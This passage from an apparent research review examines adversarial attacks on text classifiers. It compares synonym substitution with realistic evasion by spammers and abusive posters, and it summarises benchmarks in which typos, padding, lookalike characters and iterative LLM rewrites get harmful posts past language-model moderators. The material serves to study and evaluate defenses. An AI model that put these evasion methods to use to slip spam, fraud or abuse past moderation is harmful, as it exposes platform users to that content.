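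A benchmark can also reward a model for ignoring changes in meaning. TextFooler changed a review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A model that now calls the review negative is arguably right, but it is scored as wrong because the review is still labeled positive. Training on the attacker's synonym list could teach a model to ignore such changes, which may explain some of the gains that DNE, ASCC and SAFER made with that list.

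Researchers could check whether a defense has become less sensitive to words in general by also testing it on texts where the changed words reverse the correct label. A defense that scores well under attack but poorly on these texts has this problem. Morris's antonym swaps would be a starting point, though people would have to confirm the new labels.

### What stricter filters discard

Morris and colleagues conclude from TFAdjusted's low success rates that language models are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But a strict filter may also remove valid attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that their constraints won't suit every situation.

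On IMDB, TFAdjusted appears to discard many attacks that leave the label intact. TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of the reviews, and if 93% of its examples kept their sentiment, it had a label-preserving example for about 79%. TFAdjusted succeeded on 13.9%. The 85.0% and 93% figures come from different studies and different models, but changed labels could account for only about 6 points of the 71-point drop in success rate. The filters must have rejected most of the lost examples either for changes in meaning or grammar that didn't affect the label, or by mistake.

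The crowd workers' results also show that valid attacks exist. If 58% of their successes kept the sentiment, they found label-preserving examples for about 28% of the reviews, twice TFAdjusted's rate, in a few attempts each. Sentiment is the only validity criterion behind the 28% figure, and RoBERTa may be easier or harder to fool than BERT. Even so, a valid attack could probably succeed more than about 14% of the time.

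Whether substituted words must preserve the text's full meaning or only its correct label depends on what an attacker needs the text to do. If a test counts wrong labels, the substitutions must at least keep the correct label the same. A benchmark could report accuracy under both loose and strict constraints, and have people label a sample of the successful attacks on each defense. Under loose constraints, some substitutions will change the correct label, so some correct predictions will be counted as errors. Strict constraints will miss some real errors, so a ranking of defenses that holds under both settings is more credible than one based on either alone.

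## Whether imperceptible word substitution is the right threat to test

Under TextDefender's limits, an attacker can change only a few words and must keep the text close to the original. A threat model should also include who the attacker is and why the changes have to stay small.

### From pixels to words

The rule that people shouldn't notice the change comes from image research. Raina and colleagues trace it to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which showed that a tiny change to an image's pixels could make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, even though the two versions usually looked identical to people. The finding was surprising, but the paper did not present it as a security problem.

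Text has no exact counterpart to an imperceptible change to an image, because anyone who compares "perfect" with "spotless" can see the difference. Goyal and colleagues note that people notice a changed character or word more easily than altered pixels. The closest equivalent is replacing a character with a lookalike that has a different code but appears the same on screen. However, this changes a word's spelling instead of substituting another word, and software can convert many lookalikes back before the classifier processes the text.

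Researchers therefore adapted the idea. Morris distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the text looks almost the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still calls imperceptibility necessary and says researchers enforce it with proxy measures because human checks are slow and expensive. But a reader who has only the altered text can't tell that "spotless" replaced "perfect". The reader can notice odd wording or a message that makes no sense, and whether either matters depends on what the attacker wants.

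The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that misspelled words can hardly be used to attack a real system because people and grammar checkers easily spot them. Spam is a counterexample, since the message has already passed the filter by the time a recipient notices the spelling.

### Starting from the attacker's goal

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask which real attackers would need an imperceptible change. They define an adversarial example as any input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles another input. They sort attackers by the inputs each is free to submit.

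| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that must get past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| Any input that contains the required content | Spam, malware |
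| Any input at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone |

Viewers of the illegal stream will accept a cropped picture, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that subtlety can help, for instance by delaying detection. But an attacker who can't find a subtle change will use an obvious one.

Synonym attacks combine several of these categories. The attacker receives a text and must preserve its content, as in the second row, and uses natural wording to avoid suspicion, as in the third. The cap on changed words belongs to the first row, which has no example.

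Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unmodified input and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. Any defense that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack more likely to succeed. In TextDefender's AG News results, RanMASK raises the error rate on unmodified texts from 5.5% to 8.3%, so an attacker who submits ordinary texts would succeed about 50% more often.

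They accept that small changes are worth studying for other reasons. If a small enough change never alters the right answer, researchers can test a model on new inputs without having people label them. Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors, adds that such basic research may have security uses later. They object to papers that claim to make systems safer without describing a plausible attacker.

### Ten security datasets and a simple attack

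Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, applied this criticism to text a year before RobTest. They list four uses for adversarial texts: exposing security problems, measuring how a model handles varied input, explaining its decisions and providing training data. Small, natural changes matter for training data, but for security they put fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries first, and small changes and good grammar second.

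Another objection is that most attacks need confidence scores, hundreds of queries and some knowledge of language technology. Someone who posts abuse online usually has none of these and sees only whether the post appears.

Most attack papers had used film reviews, news topics and similar tasks, where few people have a motive to cheat. Chen and colleagues collected ten datasets for five security tasks, called Advbench. Their own attack, ROCKET, imitates ordinary users by adding unrelated words to the text and then making random spelling edits until the classifier's decision changes. They compared it with published attacks on BERT, giving every attack access only to the classifier's decisions. The table shows success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. DeepWordBug, the typo attack, appears in the stronger of its two settings.

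| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN (unreliable news) | 99.2% | 0.4% (1,294) | 7.0% (3,967) | 0.2% (287) | 7.2% (300) |
| SATNews (satirical news) | 96.6% | 2.9% (1,889) | 30.6% (5,102) | 1.9% (431) | 4.4% (324) |
| Amazon-LB (unverified reviews) | 92.1% | 9.0% (740) | 43.0% (1,625) | 12.4% (162) | 38.7% (219) |
| CGFake (computer-written reviews) | 99.1% | 18.2% (360) | 94.6% (401) | 68.8% (75) | 97.2% (37) |
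| HSOL (abusive tweets) | 95.7% | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 85.4% (22) | 72.4% (19) |
| Jigsaw2018 (abusive comments) | 95.5% | 12.5% (202) | 40.4% (451) | 57.6% (46) | 64.2% (79) |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 99.3% | 0.2% (962) | 2.2% (4,336) | 0.0% (264) | 1.1% (60) |
| Enron (spam) | 99.7% | 0.1% (682) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.0% (182) | 6.5% (57) |
| EDENCE (sensitive information) | 96.3% | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 79.9% (27) | 84.5% (21) |
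| FAS (sensitive information) | 97.8% | 17.4% (131) | 92.4% (306) | 77.6% (40) | 82.0% (53) |

Chen and colleagues describe ROCKET as superior overall, but it has the highest success rate on only four of the ten datasets. BERT-Attack has the highest on five, using 6 to 72 times as many queries as ROCKET.

BERT-Attack's successes also tend to lose the harmful meaning. Annotators rated 100 altered texts per attack for each of two tasks, from 0 (harmful meaning lost) to 2 (fully preserved). BERT-Attack averaged 0.45 on the review datasets and 0.35 on abusive posts, while ROCKET averaged 1.78 and 1.98. ROCKET is probably the more useful attack for both tasks. Nobody rated the other three tasks, which account for four of the five cases where BERT-Attack leads.

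The comparison has two weaknesses. Chen and colleagues chose the number and type of ROCKET's added words separately for each task, partly by how well the attack performed, which an ordinary user couldn't easily do. The experiment also doesn't separate the possible causes of TextFooler's low success rates. TextFooler can't rank words by importance without scores, but the datasets are also new, and some are very easy for BERT.

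The spam results are the most striking because every attack does badly. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reports that DeepWordBug's developers cut a classifier's accuracy on Enron emails from 99% to 40%. In the table above, the same attack never succeeds on Enron. The later test used a different classifier and withheld its scores, so a large success rate in one paper is weak evidence that an attack will work against a filter that reveals only its decisions.

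### A spammer under TextDefender's limits

A spammer sending a 200-word advertisement needs recipients to be able to read the offer and respond to it. The message need not look untouched, because recipients have never seen another version. The table compares the spammer's situation with the rules that Li and colleagues set for TextDefender.

| TextDefender's rule | Does it fit the spammer? |
|---|---|
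| Sentence similarity of at least 0.84 | No. Only the offer and the contact details have to survive. |
| At most 50 replacements per word | No. Any wording or spelling will do if recipients understand it. |
| At most 10% or 30% of the words changed | No. The spammer can rewrite the whole message or add to it. |
| At most 50 queries per word | Partly. There is a limit, but it has nothing to do with the number of words. |
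| The defender doesn't have the attacker's synonym list | Yes, until the defender has collected examples of the new spam. |
| Ensembles average their scores | No. The spammer never sees a score. |

Sentence similarity is a poor measure of whether an altered spam message still works for the spammer. Changing one digit of the phone number leaves the message almost identical to the original but makes it useless to the spammer. A message with a long unrelated passage added at the end may score poorly even though the offer is intact.

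For a 200-word message, TextDefender would allow 10,000 queries. A spammer would have to send each test message to a real account and see whether it arrived, and the provider might block the sender long before the spammer reached that limit. But a message that gets through once can go to millions of people, which makes a fairly long search worthwhile. A realistic query limit would therefore apply to a whole campaign.

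The rule about averaging matters because SAFER looked more than twice as robust with voting. Li and colleagues had good reason to distrust that result when comparing defenses, but a spam test should use the voting version because a spammer sees only the filter's decision.

The spammer benefits only when the filter lets spam through. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email is worse for the user than receiving an unwanted one. A spam test should therefore report how much altered spam gets through at a fixed rate of lost legitimate mail, whereas accuracy under attack combines the two errors.

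The test set attack, in which a spammer sends unmodified messages and relies on the filter's ordinary errors, is also a serious alternative to careful rewording. On SpamAssassin, BERT misclassifies 0.7% of unmodified emails. If that rate holds for spam, a spammer who sends 1,000 different messages would get about 7 past BERT, and ROCKET would let through about 11 more. The filter's operator therefore has little reason to accept lower clean accuracy in exchange for resistance to synonym substitution.

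### The case for word substitution

Substitution has a practical advantage over every more realistic threat, because researchers can specify exactly what the attacker may do. A list of allowed replacements defines a finite set of texts, so two defenses can be compared on the same set. The list also makes certificates possible, which guarantee that no allowed replacement will change the model's prediction on a given text. No such guarantee exists for the spammer's full range of options, because nobody can list every message that a reader would understand.

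Word substitution is also a useful test when there is no attacker. A classifier that labels a description of an actor's performance positive when it uses the word "perfect" and negative when it uses "spotless" has made a mistake that could affect honest users. Chen and colleagues agree that well-made substitutions are useful for measuring robustness to varied input, even if real attackers don't use them. The substitutions do need to be well made, though, and human ratings show that many are not synonyms. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate in *BERT is Robust!* that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analyzed changed the meaning of the text.

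If this is the purpose, TextDefender's query limit is hard to justify because, as Chen and colleagues argue, researchers who want to improve a model should have full access to it. TextDefender's limits allow more than most outside attackers could do, but too little for a thorough check of the model.

Some attackers do need natural wording. A student who submits a machine-written essay must fool a detector without making the teacher suspicious, and swapping in synonyms can help with both. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, gave teams the code for the attacks in advance. The teams handled most attacks well, but three remained difficult: lookalike characters (49.2%), paraphrases (60.6%) and synonyms (61.3%). The organizers think paraphrases and synonyms are hard because simple preprocessing can't undo them. So synonyms can be a real threat,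 though this attacker still has no reason to keep 70% or 90% of the words.

### How people evade real classifiers

The main argument against substitution is that people who want to evade a classifier have easier methods. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe years of research on spam padded with words typical of legitimate mail. In one early study, adding a fairly small number of words let through about half of the spam that two older types of filter had blocked. Gilmer and colleagues praise a study that identified deliberate misspelling as a common tactic among spammers and built a filter to resist it, although the filter could still make mistakes.

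A spammer can also write a new message instead of altering an old one. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on messages written by ChatGPT. A limit on changed words can't apply to such a message, because there is no original to compare it with.

Recent work on content moderation mostly uses this broader threat model. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) assumes the attacker is an ordinary account holder who sees only the moderation outcome and, on some systems, a confidence score. The attacker changes the text's typography and can make it look as strange as they like, as long as people can still recognize it as harmful.

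*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started from 5,002 real posts that escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. The posts contained advertising, fraud, abuse, pornography and spam, disguised with altered spellings, inserted symbols or coded expressions. Jian and colleagues sorted them into 229 groups. For each group, a language model proposed a way to rewrite the posts, received feedback on which versions the moderator caught, and revised its approach over 12 rounds. A rewrite counted as a success only if it got past the moderator while a separate judging model could still recognize the harmful intent.

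The average success rate against seven leading language models acting as moderators was 80.3%, ranging from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73.1% for GPT-5.5 to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. The attacker checked each post roughly once per round, so it needed only about a dozen decisions per post, while TextDefender allows 2,200 queries for an average news item.

These figures probably don't measure how often such posts would get through on a real platform. The moderators were general-purpose models, and a platform may combine several systems with human review. Every starting post had already escaped moderation once, so some may have needed no rewriting. People checked a sample of rewrites that had passed the moderator and found that 83.8% of those counted as successes were valid. Jian and colleagues still consider the success rate conservative, because the judging model missed harmful intent more often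 than it reported it where there was none.

The collection can't show how rare synonym substitution is, either. Jian and colleagues used a language model to select posts with signs of evasion, and it could easily have missed fluent synonym swaps. Their results do show that visible changes work against current models and are common enough to fill a large dataset.

Other recent studies fall in between. Hotoğlu and colleagues attack six spam filters with changes to characters, words and sentences and with AI-written emails, but they trained the filters themselves. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) considers a classifier that monitors posts on a website, with a human moderator to check anything that looks like an attack. The paper still defines an attack as a slight change to a text, but that assumption is more plausible here than for an unattended filter, because a moderator gives the attacker some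 reason to be subtle.

### Does robustness to synonyms carry over?

If training against substitutions also protected models from misspellings, added text and paraphrases, the choice of threat model would matter much less. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested the related question of whether training against unrealistic attacks protects models from realistic ones. It is separate from Dyrmishi's 2023 study, in which readers judged altered texts.

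They call TextFooler and the WordNet-based attack PWWS "realistic" because these attacks aim to preserve meaning and grammar, and DeepWordBug "unrealistic" because its typos are obvious. Chen and colleagues would reverse these labels. A spelling and grammar tool removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.31% of TextFooler's. This confirms that typos are easier to detect, but it doesn't show that attackers avoid them.

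Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on examples from either DeepWordBug or TextFooler. They then measured accuracy under the two substitution attacks.

| Dataset | Attack in the test | No attack examples | Trained on typos | Trained on substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film-review sentences | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
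| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on typos helps against substitutions, but it gives only 12% to 56% of the improvement from training on TextFooler's examples. Using four times as many typo examples didn't close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the typo examples cover a smaller part of the model's internal representation space, which may explain why adding more didn't help.

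The experiment doesn't show whether robustness to substitutions carries over to typos, because it never ran DeepWordBug against the models trained on TextFooler's examples. The LSTM that Morris and colleagues retrained for the TextAttack paper did become more robust to DeepWordBug, but it is one small network and lost much of its accuracy on clean text.

Defenses that look specifically for substituted words do much worse. Chen and colleagues tested one that uses word frequencies to find likely substitutions and reverse them. It restored the correct prediction for 4% to 85% of TextFooler's successful examples, depending on the dataset, but for at most 6% of DeepWordBug's and 14% of ROCKET's. It also failed on most of BERT-Attack's examples, so even protection against one source of substitutions may not extend to another.

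For certified defenses, whether imperceptible word substitution is the right threat to test depends on which changes the proof covers. SAFER's synonym list usually excludes misspellings, RanMASK's formula assumes that the text's length stays the same, and even Text-CRS can't certify a complete rewrite.

Training on more examples of real evasion doesn't reliably stop an attacker who keeps revising the text, either. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on a fixed set of moderation data from real platforms. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model but rose slightly for the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%.

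Gilmer and colleagues suggest a way to measure this kind of transfer directly. Researchers would collect several families of changes that preserve the content, train the defense on some of them and test it on the rest. For text, they could train a defense on synonyms and test it on misspellings, added sentences and paraphrases. TextDefender's defenses have not been tested this way, except on the misspellings that TextBugger mixes with its synonyms.
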